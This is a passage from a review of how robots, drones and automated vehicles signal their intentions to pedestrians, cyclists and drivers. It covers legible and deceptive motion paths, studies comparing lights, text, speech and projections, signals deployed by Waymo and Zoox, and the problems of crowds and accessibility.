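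A pavement robot can't change its grip to show what it will do, so it has to rely more on its path and speed. Even so, these results favour small departures from the expected path, of the order of the 4.4% in the example, over exaggerated ones.

### Where the onlooker stands

The model also assumes that the onlooker knows exactly where the robot is. A person sees it from one side and may hardly notice a swerve straight towards or away from them. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa correct for this in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* by projecting the path onto the onlooker's two-dimensional view and measuring its cost there. For someone watching from the side of a table, the farther of two bottles appears higher in that view, so the improved path swings upwards instead of sideways. That path is less clear to someone looking down from above.

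People watching a simulated robot arm guessed the right object 20% of the time when its path was planned without regard to their viewpoint, and 44% of the time when the path took their viewpoint into account. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that from some angles the arm alone can't make the goal clear, and that the robot might have to move its head and body as well.

Objects can also hide the robot. When Nikolaidis and colleagues allowed for this, their software planned a path with all the exaggeration in the visible parts and a straight line through the hidden part. They tested this on 94 people, using a dot that passed behind a screen with a small window in it. Partway through, people who saw the path that used the window had a better idea of the goal than the other group. Once the dot had come out from behind the screen, the two groups guessed about equally well, as the model without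 memory predicts.

On a street, a robot that emerges from behind a parked van has to show its intent from scratch, because people on the near side could not see its earlier movement. Several people may also be watching from different angles, and a swerve that is obvious to someone walking beside the robot may be invisible to someone it is approaching head-on. The planner has to choose which onlooker to plan for, and the strongest candidate is the person whose path the robot is about to cross. *But Where Are You Going?* adds that legibility also depends on the observer's role, because people in different roles know different things about what the robot is doing. A shop assistant loading a delivery robot may know its route, while a passer-by has only its movement to go on.

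### Which side the robot will pass on

Two people who meet in a corridor have a space-sharing conflict. To resolve it, they need to know who will pass on which side, and knowing each other's destination doesn't tell them that. Yet researchers who brought legible motion from tabletops to mobile robots mostly kept trying to convey the robot's destination.

In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) compared the alternatives in two experiments. They built a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long from room dividers. In the first experiment, 45 people played factory inspectors, walking back and forth to put stickers on a board at each end. A slim wheeled robot drove the other way, so they met it head-on each time. Each person did this with five versions of the robot's software, in varying order. One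 version was designed only to drive efficiently and avoid collisions, and the other four added a reward for making some intent clear early.

| What the robot's movement was meant to show | Rated competence (out of 9) | Seconds before closest approach that the conflict was resolved | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 5.05 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Its destination | 4.62 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
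| A passing side picked at random beforehand | 5.05 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| A passing side that adapts to the walker | 5.66 | 1.16 | 0.19 |
| The side emerging from both parties' movement | 5.75 | 1.63 | 0.23 |

The version in the last row is an older method called Social Momentum. It treats the robot and the walker as a pair turning around each other, and steers the robot to strengthen whichever direction of turn has begun.

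Showing the robot's destination was no better than showing nothing, and on some measures worse. In a corridor, the efficient path to the far end runs down the middle, and that path also shows the destination best, so legible and predictable motion are the same. The robot therefore drove straight at the person. Participants complained that it "ignored my location" and that they were about to bump into it every time. They also changed speed more abruptly around it than around any of the three robots that showed which side they would pass on.

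The formula still applies here, but with a different list of goals. In the worked example, R and L can instead be the gaps on either side of an oncoming walker. The numbers stay the same, but the walker can now use the bend through (1,1.5) to tell which gap the robot is heading for and decide where to step next.

The two adaptive versions also moved away from the side the walker seemed to be choosing, so people may have liked them more for giving way than for being clear. The version that picked a side at random helps separate these effects. It resolved conflicts about a second earlier than the robot that gave no signal, and people walked more smoothly around it, but they rated it no more competent. One said that it "didn't adapt to my walking style". Committing to a side early seems to help people coordinate with a robot, but they seem to like it more when it also gives way.

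In 69% of all encounters, the pair passed on the side favored by local custom. The random version went against that custom about half the time and still did better on the measures of movement than the two versions that left the choice of side to the walker.

Conflict resolution does not directly measure whether people understand the robot, though. It records the moment from which the two parties would pass at least 0.8 metres apart if both held their course. A robot that moves aside early creates that clearance itself, whether or not the walker has understood anything. When Goyal and colleagues asked people whether they could quickly tell where the robot wanted to go, the five versions did not differ significantly. Where the robot is going may be the wrong thing to ask about in a corridor, but this question was the only direct measure of understanding. The experiment shows that some ways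 of moving make an encounter go better, but it gives weaker evidence that people read the robot's intent sooner.

The second experiment repeated the task with 45 new people, who also listened to a recorded passage and answered questions about it on a phone as they walked. They met three of the five versions: Social Momentum, the adaptive passing side and the plain robot, which showed nothing. The extra task did distract people, as walking speed fell from 1.11 to 0.96 metres per second and reported mental effort doubled. They rated the three robots about the same but moved differently around them. Conflicts resolved 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum, 1.78 with the adaptive side and 0.81 with the plain robot, and people accelerated less around Social Momentum than around the plain robot.

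Goyal and colleagues predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but the benefit was about the same in both groups. The two groups were different people, though, because the data on attentive people came from the first experiment. People on their phones may respond to a robot moving aside without consciously noticing the signal. If so, a survey of passers-by would understate how much the movement helps them.

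The observer model can also represent inattention. Goyal and colleagues divide the cost by a number λ, and a larger λ means the movement changes the observer's mind less. With λ = 2 in the worked example, P(R) halfway is 0.57 on the straight path and 0.62 on the bent one, so a distracted person who sees the bend ends up about as sure as an attentive person who sees a straight path. In the experiment, the researchers varied the walkers' attention but not λ, and they leave estimating λ while the robot moves to future work.

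The participants differed from typical bystanders. They averaged about 22 or 23 years old, were fairly familiar with robots, and were told what the robot was there for before each met it many times within an hour. The robot moved at 0.33 metres per second, less than a third of walking speed, whereas delivery robots sometimes overtake pedestrians. A faster robot leaves less time to notice a bend in its path, and nobody in these studies had to decide within a second or two.

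### Flight paths

Drones have more ways to move, and people have less experience of reading them. Szafir, Mutlu and Fong (2014), in *Communication of Intent in Assistive Free Flyers*, worked on the problem at about the same time as Dragan and Srinivasa, but borrowed from animation instead of deriving paths from a formula. They divided flight into 11 basic actions, such as hovering, approaching a person or avoiding an object, and altered them in three ways. The drone could fly in an arc, speed up and slow down gradually, or first move backwards by about 30% of the distance, like a cartoon character winding up to run.

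In a first online study, 85 people watched ten short videos of a virtual drone in a warehouse and paused each one when they knew what the drone would do next. Easing raised the score for speed and accuracy when all the actions were analysed together. Arcing combined with easing helped when the drone was avoiding a person. Moving backwards first lowered the score, apparently because it delayed the drone's start in the right direction. A drone that backs up before setting off may also briefly fly towards a bystander.

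In the second study, 24 people sat in a room while a small drone scanned codes placed around them, once with the altered movements and once without. They believed that two different operators were flying it. They preferred the operator whose drone used the altered movements, found that drone's flight more natural and felt safer near it. These answers are about comfort, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to predict where the drone would go, so the evidence that the movements convey intent comes only from the online videos.

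Szafir's team soon began adding signals to the drone. *Communicating Directionality in Flying Robots* (Szafir, Mutlu and Fong, 2015) reports that three of the team's signal designs helped people predict the drone's direction more quickly and accurately than they could with no signal.

Other researchers have used movement alone as a code. In *Investigation of Communicative Flight Paths for small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Duncan, Beachly and colleagues borrowed patterns from bird flight to express states such as a low battery or an imminent landing, hoping that the general public would understand them. *Aerial Flight Paths for Communication* (2021) instead asked untrained people what they thought a drone's movements meant and how they would react.

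*Conceptual Design of Human-Drone Communication in Collaborative Environments* (2020) defines four special flight patterns, one of which signals a request to occupy the space where a person is standing. The person replies with arm signs like those that ground crew use to guide aircraft. This could work for people who work with the drone, but a householder who doesn't know the pattern would just see a drone flying oddly overhead.

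A figure that a drone flies only to communicate is an explicit signal, and people have to learn its meaning, as they would with the colours of a lamp. Such figures also take time to fly. In *Swarm sign language* (2026), where drones fly shapes for other drones to recognise, each shape lasts between 7 and 12 seconds, which is too long for a person under a descending parcel. People don't need to learn a code to read an arc that starts early and leads where the drone is going, and flying it adds little time.

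### Misleading movement

A planner that can raise the probability an observer assigns to the true goal can also lower it. *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) uses the same observer model to plan paths that minimise P(actual goal). In the worked example, a robot heading for R lowers P(R) to 0.27 by first bending through (−1,1.5). When there are only two goals, minimising P(actual goal) is the same as making the motion legible for the wrong goal.

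Dragan and colleagues also asked six people and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a dot. Most of the six people's paths headed for a decoy goal and veered off late, and the software produced paths of much the same shape. In a later test with 313 people, this strategy fooled more of them than swinging between the two goals or steering down the middle.

Twelve people then played a game against a real robot arm in which they guessed which bottle it would take. After it tricked them, they rated it a better opponent and trusted it less. Five of the twelve thought the misleading movement was unintentional, and some of them attributed it to how they thought the arm had to bend. In repeated games the decoy stopped being the best trick because people learned from it, but a bystander who meets a robot only once can't learn this way.

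Public robots are more likely to mislead people accidentally than deliberately, and the same calculation can detect this. A robot planning to pass a walker on the right may swing left around a puddle and, for about a second, appear to be passing on the left. Software can run each planned path through the observer model, then reject the path or slow the robot if the wrong side becomes more probable while the walker is close enough to act on it.

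### Where the method runs out

All of these results depend on a cost function that represents what the onlooker expects, and for an unfamiliar machine the designer has to guess it. Dragan and Srinivasa's participants expected the dot and the human to take the straight path, but they did not agree about HERB. When the researchers questioned five more people, each imagined a different reach. One thought the hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. A legible path exaggerates away from what people expect, so if the designer guesses wrong, the exaggeration may go in a direction that means nothing to them.

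Dragan and Srinivasa suggest learning the cost function from demonstrations by the person concerned, or letting that person get used to the robot. These remedies suit colleagues and owners better than passers-by, who have no such contact with the robot. *SLOT-V* (2022) trains the observer model on data instead of assuming its form, which seems more promising for public places if the data come from people who have never met the machine. Wheeled robots on pavements have one advantage over HERB, since people have plenty of experience with things that roll.

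Crowds are harder than the hallway experiments, which had one walker and one robot. On a busy pavement, passing to the left of one person may mean cutting to the right of another, and a bend that reassures the first can alarm the second. Using the formula, Dragan and Srinivasa found that with three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because any exaggeration points to one of its neighbours. A robot threading between two groups has the same problem, so it cannot make its intention clearer by exaggerating its path. It can still slow down, or wait until there are fewer people nearby.

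Exaggerated movement also needs room. When Dragan and Srinivasa added an obstacle, the legible path passed closer to it than an onlooker would expect, to stay away from the wrong goal. On a pavement the obstacle might be a kerb, a pushchair or another person, so minimum clearances have to override the legibility score.

Many machines have goals that aren't places. A floor-cleaning robot's goal is to cover an area, and its next turn depends on which strip it has already done. The formula can sometimes still work if a list of outcomes replaces the list of places. Dragan and her co-workers used it this way for pointing gestures. For a car at a crossing, the outcomes are yielding and driving on. The lane fixes the path, so the car can signal that it will yield by braking earlier than necessary instead of by bending its path.

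This works only if different intentions require different movements. If they don't, the costs are equal, the exponentials cancel, and the formula returns the onlooker's initial belief. The drone hovering over a garden has this problem, so flight planning cannot show the householder why it is there.

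## Choosing lights, words, sounds and projections

When a machine's movement can't show what it is about to do, or there is no room to exaggerate the movement, the designer has to add an explicit signal. The designer must choose its message, channel and timing, and decide how the machine should behave if the signal and the movement disagree, which can happen when a plan changes or a lamp fails.

### Four channels on one robot

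Most studies test one kind of signal on one machine, which makes it hard to compare a light in one study with a voice in another. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of signal on Spot, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. They filmed it meeting a pedestrian at a crossing, turning, passing someone and starting to move. In each situation the robot followed the same path whatever signal it gave, so any difference in people's answers came from the signal.

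The first channel was posture. Spot leaned or twisted towards a turn, stretched forward before moving ahead, and bowed, crouched or sat to give way. The second was a set of lights that signalled left, right or yielding. The other two were written text and synthesised speech, which used the same short phrases, such as "TURNING LEFT" and "ROBOT CROSSING".

The team made 78 clips of about ten seconds each. Some had no signal, some had one, and others had two that either agreed or contradicted each other. Each of 210 people recruited online watched ten clips. After each clip, they predicted the robot's next action from six options: turn left, turn right, go straight on, let the pedestrian go first, stop, or something else. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were and how much they trusted the robot to move safely around people.

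Without a signal, people chose the right answer about 14% of the time, slightly less than the 17% they would get by picking one of the six options at random. Posture raised this to about 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and text to 88%. All four improvements were statistically significant.

The test favored text, though, because someone who reads "TURNING LEFT" and then picks "Turn Left" from a list has almost nothing to interpret. The researchers had also enlarged the robot's display in the videos and shown participants a diagram of the signals beforehand, which no passer-by would get. Cohen and colleagues warn that online video may overstate how well explicit signals work in person. The figure for posture doesn't measure how well a legible path would work, because the path never varied and the researchers had not tuned the postures to be as clear as possible.

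Confidence was a poor guide to understanding. People who saw no signal rated their confidence at about 4.7 and were nearly always wrong. Those who saw the postures were right three times as often but rated their confidence at only 4.2. A designer who had asked only about confidence would have dropped the postures. With speech or text, confidence rose above 5.5.

Trust ranged from about 4.5 without a signal to a little over 5 with text or speech, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is reasonable, since knowing that a robot will turn left gives people no reason to believe that it will check for them first.

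Adding a second, matching signal did not make predictions more accurate than a single explicit signal did, although two explicit signals together gave the highest confidence, about 6.1. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people may have had too much to process at once. The main reason for having two channels is that one may fail, which a video can't show. Every viewer could see the screen and hear the speech, whereas on a street a bus may drown out the voice or another person may block the display.

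### State the machine's plan, not the pedestrian's

Text can describe what the machine is doing, such as "STOPPING", or tell people what to do, such as "WALK". Reviewers call the first kind of message allocentric and the second egocentric. The 55 reviews that Tran and colleagues compared favour allocentric messages.

An instruction is safe only if the machine has checked everything that could hurt anyone who reads it. If a car stops for a woman at the kerb and displays "WALK", a man on the far side may read the same sign and step out in front of a van in the other lane. The car's software may not have detected the van, and it can't stop the van in any case. "STOPPING" would be true for both people, and each would still have a reason to look at the rest of the road.

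Even so, people in some experiments preferred instructions, probably because an instruction saves them a step. A pedestrian who sees "WALK" doesn't have to work out that she can cross, as she would if she saw "STOPPING". But she would have checked for the van while working that out. Other studies found that advice made no difference to preference. Describing the machine also need not make a message much less clear, since the phrases on Spot gave no orders and people still did best with text.

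Descriptions need careful wording, too. "PEDESTRIAN CROSSING", one of Spot's phrases, is also the term for a place to cross in many countries. "TURNING LEFT" is clear to someone walking behind a robot, but a person facing it has to reverse the direction.

Reviewers also tend to rank information about what the vehicle will do above information about whether it has detected someone, though not in every study. They disagree much more about the form of the signal. Tran and colleagues considered combining the experiments into one statistical estimate but decided against it, because studies used the same name for different measures and often didn't report the size of their effects. There is therefore no pooled estimate of whether lights work better than symbols.

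They propose a small set of signals that every vehicle would share, with optional additions for particular places and users. They compare it with car indicators, where rules fix the colour, flashing rate and visibility while manufacturers choose between a simple bulb and a strip that lights up in sequence. The comparison shows how much a standard can leave open, but indicators had decades to become familiar, and nobody would recognise a new signal at first.

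### What each channel asks of a bystander

Researchers have studied some channels far more than others. The table shows how many publications in the review by Tran and colleagues covered each one, and its last column gives the condition a bystander must meet for the signal to work.

| Channel | Publications | What the bystander has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lights | 163 | Know what the colour or pattern means |
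| Displays with text or symbols | 153 | Face the screen, be close enough and know the language or symbol |
| Faces, eyes and other human features | 47 | Guess what an expression says about movement |
| Sounds and speech | 44 | Hear it and tell which machine it came from |
| Projections on the ground | 37 | Look at the right patch of ground in suitable light |

Lights work at a distance and don't depend on language, but apart from familiar ones, such as indicators and brake lights, their meaning isn't obvious. A strip that fills from the centre outwards could mean that the car is speeding up, slowing down or charging its battery, so reviewers call most urgently for standards on lights. The main lighting rules in the United States and Canada also limit the colours, positions, brightness and flashing patterns of exterior lamps, and some designs that do well in a laboratory would be illegal on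 a road there. The turquoise lamps that show a car is driving itself avoid the colours that already mean something in traffic, but they don't show what the car will do next.

People can understand text without learning a code, but only if they can read the language. In 2018 the startup Drive.ai was testing robotaxis in Dallas with screens on their sides that displayed English text, according to Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018). Many people in Dallas speak Spanish at home, and young children can't read. Symbols avoid some of these problems, though their meanings vary between countries.

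A display's position matters as well as its content. *Analytical Study on the Exposedness of Potential Positions for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon, 2025) found that pedestrians waiting to cross most often see a car's wheels, front fenders and headlights. It recommends putting displays on at least two of the windscreen, front fenders and side mirrors, so that a person who can't see one may see another.

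Sound is the only one of these channels that reaches people who aren't looking, which makes it attractive for pavements, where many people never look at the robot. It also reaches everyone else within earshot. Duffy's *Waymo Is Training First Responders To Interact With Autonomous Vehicles* mentions Waymo's cars driving around a parking lot honking at one another incessantly. Each honk may have been a correct response by that car's software, but none of them helped the neighbours. One remedy is to aim the sound. Slides from the robotaxi company Zoox, published by the vehicle-lighting news service DVN (2023), show a row of speakers that would send directional sound to people near or far. This would annoy fewer people, but it would only be useful if the vehicle picked out the right person.

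Projection puts the message on the ground where paths will cross. A robot could draw its next two metres of path on the pavement, so a person wouldn't have to work out which way "left" is. But a projected line fades in bright sun, breaks up on gravel or snow and disappears under the feet of a crowd. Carmakers have shown concepts with projected crossings and lines, and Audi had a laser that spelled out "Stop!" in front of pedestrians. International vehicle rules allow only white symbols in road projections, and the deployments that Tran and colleagues describe include no projections.

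Faces are popular on small robots because they make the robots seem friendly. Eyes can also carry information if they turn towards the robot's next direction or towards a person it has detected. Painted eyes, or animated eyes not linked to a sensor, give a false impression of awareness. A parent who sees a robot's eyes pointing at her child may reasonably think the robot has noticed the child.

Researchers have also tried signals on phones, watches and clothing (27 publications). These suit workers on a site, because their employer can issue the devices, but signals for bystanders can't depend on equipment they don't have.

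### What companies have deployed

Companies use far fewer kinds of signal than researchers have proposed. Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, has gone furthest with explicit signals. Its Jaguar cars have a light display on the roof, around the lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. Waymo introduced the display in 2020 to help customers find their ride. According to Waymo's *California Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2024), it may show the company's logo, the rider's two initials, or icons such as those for boarding and a pedestrian crossing.

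One of these icons signals that a passenger may be about to open a parked car's door into a cyclist's path, which the car can't show through movement. Waymo's *Keeping riders and other road users safe with Safe Exit features* (2023) explains that the car's software detects when a ride has ended, so the display shows a figure getting in or out. Passengers also get a warning inside when a cyclist approaches. Waymo reports testing the features with people who ride in the cars, both employees and regular riders, but gives no figures on whether cyclists understand the icon.

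In 2023 Waymo also prepared two messages about crossing, according to TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions*. Moving grey and white rectangles meant that the car was yielding to pedestrians, and a yellow figure meant that someone was crossing. Both describe the situation instead of giving an order, as the reviews advise. The yellow figure may be most useful to a driver approaching from behind, who can see that the car has stopped but not the person in front of it. The rectangles are harder to understand, since a moving rectangle doesn't suggest giving way.

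The display also has to serve several audiences. A pedestrian who sees two letters on it has to work out that they are initials meant for a customer. The company can limit this confusion by giving safety messages priority over initials whenever someone is close to the car.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, relies mostly on signals that drivers already know. According to Amazon, the vehicle shows other drivers its next move with ordinary turn signals and brake lights. It also has recorded messages for unusual situations. Those printed in Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) include "The vehicle is about to move. Please stay back." The first sentence describes the vehicle, and the second is a request that is safe to follow whatever other traffic is doing.

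Another message, "The Vehicle won't move, you can approach", is riskier, because a person who trusts it may walk in front of the vehicle. At Zoox, a remote operator who can see the situation starts each message, so a human judges whether it is true at that moment. This works for a stranded vehicle surrounded by firefighters, but it would be far too slow for an ordinary crossing, which lasts a few seconds. Waymo's cars can also speak to bystanders through an external speaker, which the company mentions on its help page as part of dealing with threats to a passenger.

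According to Tran and colleagues, Baidu's Apollo Go and Pony.ai in China rely mainly on the movement of their cars to communicate, while WeRide uses a conventional horn, in keeping with local driving habits. They found no public documentation of widely used signalling equipment on Baidu's or Pony.ai's robotaxis. But they searched for research in English and say that Chinese deployments are sparsely documented, so the lack of documentation is weak evidence that the cars have no such equipment.

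Delivery robots differ more from one another. Coco's robots have lights, flags and operating sounds that make people notice them. Kiwibot and Serve Robotics have added eyes, and some of these robots show emojis or other images. Kiwibot has also explored turning its robots into moving billboards. An advert on the same screen as a turn signal competes for the attention of the people who most need the signal.

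Tran and colleagues describe the narrowing from research to deployment as a funnel, and treat it as a sign that the field is converging on simple, robust signals. But cost and lighting law would produce the same funnel even if simple signals worked no better than elaborate ones. Deployment shows which signals companies can build, license and keep working in the rain, but it gives little evidence of whether passers-by understand them.

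### Machines without an obvious front

An ordinary car's bonnet shows which way it is likely to go. Zoox's vehicle has identical ends and can drive in either direction, with reflectors that mark the driving direction. According to electrive's *Zoox upgrades robotaxi ahead of series production* (2026), the company moved the reflectors and made them change colour before starting series production in 2026, so that people could tell the front from the rear more easily. Engadget's *Amazon Zoox's latest robotaxi looks (marginally) less like a toy car* adds that the speaker and microphone on the door now allow two-way conversation.

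Bystanders can't easily tell which way a four-rotor drone is about to go, since it can fly sideways as easily as forwards. Aircraft have long shown pilots their direction with a red light on the left wing and a green one on the right, but pilots learn that code and householders don't. In 2015, Szafir, Mutlu and Fong added lights to drones to show where they were about to fly. The four designs were modelled on a car's indicators, a beacon, the glow of a jet engine and a pair of eyes, and they differed in how precisely they showed the direction. Three of the designs helped people predict where the drone would go, and the fourth did not.

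The study is more than ten years old, but its idea still suits a delivery drone, whose lights could point towards the landing spot before it moves. A ring of lights around the body shows horizontal direction best, but the danger to someone standing under a descending parcel comes from above. The drone would therefore need a separate signal for descent, such as all the lights flashing together, with a spoken warning until people had learned what the new signal meant.

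### Showing a signal only when it helps

A sign that is always on gives people something to look at when they don't need it. One that comes on at a fixed distance is simple to build, but the right distance varies because some pedestrians look at an approaching car earlier than others. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, built a sign that lights up only when the car's and the pedestrian's intentions seem to conflict.

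1. The software takes one party, say the car, and finds the time T it needs to reach the point where the two paths cross. It then works out how hard the other party would have to speed up or slow down to arrive at the same moment: a = 2(d − vT)/T², where d is the other party's distance from that point and v is their speed.
2. The value of a suggests who will go first. Suppose a pedestrian is 4 metres from the point and walking at 1.3 metres per second. If the car will arrive in 2 seconds, a is 0.7 metres per second squared. She would have to speed up sharply to get there with it, so she will probably wait. If the car needs 4 seconds, a is −0.15, so she is slightly ahead and either could go first. The researchers fitted the dividing line between going and waiting to 275 real encounters, filmed by drones at junctions without traffic lights.
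3. The software turns these tendencies into two numbers between 0 and 1, p for how strongly the pedestrian leans towards going first and c for the car. The cooperation score is c(1 − p) + p(1 − c). If p is 0.05 and c is 0.95, the score is 0.905, both sides agree and the sign stays off. If both are 0.9, the score is 0.18. The sign appears when both parties lean the same way and the score is below 0.9.

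In a virtual-reality test, 32 people crossed a two-lane road while an automated car approached from one direction and a human-driven car from the other, both at 7 metres per second (about 25 kilometres an hour). The automated car either gave way or kept going. Each person crossed with no sign, with a sign that came on at 25 metres, and with the selective sign. The signs read "WALK" when the automated car gave way and "DON'T WALK" when it kept going.

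| Measure | No sign | Sign at 25 metres | Selective sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car gives way: length of the encounter (seconds) | 10.06 | 8.77 | 7.63 |
| Car gives way: attention to surroundings (self-rated, 0–10) | 7.31 | 6.25 | 7.00 |
| Car keeps going: time until the pedestrian began to stop (seconds) | 3.04 | 2.96 | 2.17 |
| Car keeps going: attention to surroundings (self-rated, 0–10) | 7.11 | 5.97 | 7.17 |

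The fixed sign sped people up when the car gave way, but it also made them pay less attention to everything else. In trials where the automated car kept going, the average time gap people left between themselves and the human-driven car was shorter with the fixed sign (2.86 seconds) than with the selective one (3.25 seconds), so a sign that is accurate about its own car can still make another car more dangerous.

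The selective sign came on in only 17 of the 32 trials in which the car kept going. It came on every time the car gave way, so its advantage in those trials must have come from its timing. The fixed sign lit up about 1.4 seconds before the car began to brake. One participant looked at the car only after the fixed sign was already on, paused, and took several seconds to decide. With the selective sign, the same person set off a second after it appeared.

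Sun and colleagues told participants which car was automated and asked them to cross as fast as they could without a collision, conditions that would make any sign more welcome. Their software also had to account for only one pedestrian. The wording is a bigger concern, because the reviews warn against telling pedestrians to "WALK" when a car is approaching in the next lane. A sign can be both well timed and safely worded, so the obvious next experiment is to test the same selective sign with the word "STOPPING".

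When a vehicle signals selectively, a pedestrian can't tell whether its sign is off because everything is clear or because the sign is broken. This is one more reason the vehicle has to be safe without the sign.

### False signals and too much trust

In de Winter and Dodou's light-strip example, pedestrians trusted a false signal at their 19th encounter, after 18 without a failure. Those 18 encounters gave them much less assurance than they seem to have felt, since they ruled out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 15%. In the worked example of the crossing game, crossing was worthwhile only if the chance that the car wouldn't yield was below about one in 1,000. A person would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to establish that with the same confidence, so only the manufacturer can collect enough evidence.

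Of the 620 publications in Tran and colleagues' review, only 14 examine malfunctions, misleading signals, over-trust and similar problems, while 163 concern lights.

Some clips of Spot contained contradictory signals. In one kind, the robot's body twisted left while its text announced a right turn. Viewers' confidence fell more sharply when posture contradicted an explicit signal than when two explicit signals contradicted each other. But it did not fall below the level for clips with no signal, and trust dropped only slightly. Cohen and colleagues had expected contradictions to do more damage. The small effect suggests that many people will pick one of the two signals and carry on almost as sure as before, so designers may not be able to rely on a mismatch to make people careful. People may be warier on a street, though, because they risk nothing by picking the wrong signal when watching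 a video.

The machine therefore has to detect for itself when its signals contradict its movement. A single plan should control both the wheels and the lamps, and a separate check should compare the actual steering and speed with what the lamps show. If they disagree, the machine should slow down or stop and turn the signal off. Changing the movement to match the signal would be a mistake if the machine had changed its plan because a child ran into its path.

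A lamp that signals yielding should stay off when the system is uncertain, but a warning of movement can come on even then, because a false warning only makes someone wait unnecessarily. If false warnings are too frequent, though, people will learn to ignore them, as they do car alarms.

### A signal for the turning delivery robot

A delivery robot about to turn left across a pedestrian's path should slow down and flash an amber indicator on its left side. It should give a short spoken warning only if the pedestrian is still on course to collide with it.

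Indicator lights are a reasonable choice for signalling turns, even though lights did worse than text in the clips of Spot. Cohen and colleagues give one figure for lights across all four situations, including yielding, for which traffic has no established light. Traffic does have one for turning, and almost everyone who walks beside roads already knows it. An indicator is also on the side the robot will turn towards, so a person facing the robot doesn't have to reverse left and right. Text on a knee-high robot would be too low for someone walking beside it, and would only help people who read that language. A projected arrow would vanish in sunlight, and someone walking beside the robot couldn't see a face on its front.

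The robot is also so low that someone looking ahead won't see an indicator lamp at knee height. The lamp should wrap around the left side and be repeated near the top of the flagpole that many of these robots carry, where it is closer to eye level.

Two seconds' notice of a turn is a reasonable starting point. A car's indicator flashes once or twice a second, so a pedestrian would see two to four flashes, and at walking pace she would cover about two and a half metres. Much more notice could mislead her on a pavement with several doorways, because she couldn't tell which one the robot was heading for. During those two seconds the robot should slow down and, if there is room, start to veer slightly left, so that its movement matches the light.

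If she keeps walking towards the point where the paths cross, the robot should stop and say "Robot turning". This follows the principle of the selective sign, since the robot speaks only when someone can use the message, and most people nearby never hear it. The phrase leaves out "left" because people may be facing either way. Someone who doesn't understand the words will still hear a voice close by and look down at the light.

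The robot should then wait for her to pass or stop, since the signal gives it no right of way. If the lamp has failed, the robot can still turn once the space is empty. If its plan changes from left to right, it should stop, cancel the first signal and restart the two-second count. It is still unclear whether people accept a car's signal from a robot the size of a suitcase. To find out, researchers should run the robot past pedestrians who have never seen one and record what they do before it turns.

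## Reaching crowds and people with disabilities

A delivery robot that flashes an amber lamp and gives a short spoken warning before it turns works well for one pedestrian who can see, hear and understand both signals. But on a busy pavement, the robot may have six people around it, including one who is deaf and one with a guide dog, and a second robot close behind.

### One message, several readers

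Anyone who can see a lamp can read it, including people it wasn't meant for. Even a word that is true for everyone, such as "STOPPING", doesn't show whom the car is stopping for. If two people on opposite kerbs both see the word, the slower one can't tell whether the car will still be waiting when she reaches its lane.

Designers have proposed two main ways to address one person. A tracker light on the windscreen comes on when the car detects a pedestrian, points towards her and follows her across the road. A projection draws something on the road, such as a line where the car will stop. Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface*, showed videos of six designs, including these two, to 12 people, some deaf or hard of hearing and others researchers or designers. The group ranked the tracker last and found it far more mentally demanding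 than a plain light strip (15.9 against 7.0 on a 21-point scale). The tracker would probably do worse in a crowd, because each person would have to judge whether a small light was pointing at them or at their neighbour.

The projection came fourth, but Xu and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which people preferred projection when the car encountered several pedestrians. A line on the road marks a place instead of a person, so it gives the same correct information to everyone who can see it.

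Several machines may also signal at once. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025) tested a system that projects each vehicle's intended path on the ground. People felt about as safe when several vehicles projected paths as when one did, but their workload was higher, and some said the dense, changing lines made decisions harder. Projections from several vehicles were still better than no projections. The paper suggests delaying or smoothing the projections when traffic is dense, though a delay gives people less warning.

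A city can also require the machines to keep apart, which works without bystanders having to read anything. The City of Auburn, in Washington State, requires at least 50 feet (15 metres) between delivery robots in the same crosswalk or on the same side of a road.

### One light for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers

The people around a car also move at different speeds and see it from different positions. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) tested whether one light could serve pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. Forty people aged 21 to 30 took all three roles in virtual reality by walking, pedalling a stationary bicycle, and steering with a wheel and pedals.

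Each participant acted as a pedestrian crossing a two-lane road, a driver turning left at a junction where three cars each had to wait for another, and a cyclist riding straight on while automated cars turned right across the cycle path. Each role came in three versions: with nobody else involved, with people standing nearby, and with someone crossing the participant's path. Everyone did all nine situations with and without the signal, a cyan band around the automated car that pulsed slowly when the car was giving way.

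| Measure | No signal | Light band |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (−3 to 3) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.24 | 7.81 |
| Drivers: seconds before entering the junction | 15.05 | 13.79 |
| Cyclists: seconds before entering the junction | 18.84 | 20.24 |

The light did not significantly change how soon pedestrians stepped out. It helped drivers break the deadlock, but cyclists entered the junction later with it. They may have been more careful, or they may have spent the time reading the light, since in two of the three versions they looked at the automated cars more when it was there. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second covers five metres of road in each extra second spent looking at a car. Cyclists also felt less safe than the other two groups, although the simulator's sluggish brakes may explain part of that.

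Colley and colleagues conclude that road users don't need separate signals, because people switch between walking, cycling and driving, different road users often meet the same car at the same time, and parallel messages would add clutter. These are good reasons, but the experiment didn't compare the shared signal with role-specific ones. It also staged one encounter at a time, and the car always gave way to the participant, so nobody had to work out whether the light was meant for someone else.

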